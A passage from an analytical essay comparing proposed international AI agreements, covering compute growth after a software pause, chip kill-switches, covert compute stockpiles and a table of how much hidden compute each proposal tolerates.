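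As a rough upper end, Berg and Ho calculated that a national AI project in the United States could gather the equivalent of about 27 million H100s by the end of 2027 and use them for a 100-day training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They assumed ample money and political support, and weren't writing about a treaty. But if an agreement concentrated chips in a few large sites, much of the work of gathering them would already be done.

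Davidson thinks this is Plan A's main weakness. The plan halts software progress around 2030 but lets compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If an intelligence explosion runs five times faster for every tenfold increase in compute, it would run 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A state that broke out could also use every algorithm that the plan had published but forbidden. Kokotajlo accepts the general point and expects a broken deal to restart the race with 10 to 100 times more compute.

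The plan would remedy this by making each country's new chips easy for its rival to destroy. The United States would build its data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, and the chips would stop unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other side. Davidson doubts this would work fast enough. Detecting the breach could take days, and the cheating state could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before anyone destroyed the data centers. It might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism in advance.

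Davidson's most serious doubt is whether the victim would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centers, China would expect to lose its own. Each country would also keep its older chips in storage, in the same proportions as before the deal, when the United States had about 80% of the world's compute and China 8%. If both lost their newer chips, China would therefore have a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half. Davidson suggests that governments could program reliable AI systems to bomb a cheating state's data centers without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies.

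If the pre-deal stock was 200 million H100e, China's 8% share, held in storage, would be 16 million, or 32 times the covert project in the scenario. The 500,000 hidden chips would therefore add little in an open race. But while the deal held, a state could use them to develop the algorithms and models it would run on the stored chips the day it broke out.

Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments ban new chips and factories at first and let AI improve slowly through software. This would leave much less compute for a breakout, and governments could add more later if needed. But hidden chips would then remain a constant share of the world's stock instead of a shrinking one, and the software improvements would probably leak to whoever owned the hidden chips. Davidson would limit the leaks with better security and with algorithms that run well only on the legal projects'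 hardware. The choice depends on whether a government fears a sneak-out or a breakout more, and Davidson is unsure which plan is safer.

### How much is tolerable

Few of these papers give a share of the world's compute that a cheating state could hold without much danger. The last column below converts their figures to shares, using a world total of 22 million H100e at the end of 2025 unless the scenario has its own total.

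| Proposal | Hidden compute it accepts or assumes | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1.5% untracked, 500,000 H100e in the covert branch | 1.5% and 0.25% of the 2029 stock |
| Clymer | 5% of China's own chips | About 0.3% |
| Aguirre | No cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100e | 0.5% |
| Miotti and colleagues | No cluster above 10¹⁹, about 10,000 H100e | 0.05% |
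| Scher and colleagues | No unmonitored cluster above 16 H100e | Under 0.0001% |
| Davidson | No figure | |

The entries measure different things. Clymer's 5% is an assumption about what China could hide, not a proposed limit. The limits proposed by Aguirre, Miotti and Scher apply to each cluster separately, so a state could own many smaller clusters without exceeding them. *How to Catch a GPU* accepts no hidden capacity above an agreement's threshold. By that standard, verification would fail on the first day under any of these limits if one state held a large share of the million or so chips that the paper predicts will remain unexplained.

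A fixed number of hidden chips can also do more each year. At the same threefold yearly rate, 1,200 chips will do four years from now what 100,000 do today, so the number an agreement can overlook would have to shrink every year. Astral Codex Ten expects that dangerous AI could eventually be trained on academic-grade hardware, at which point two governments that don't trust each other could no longer make a deal.
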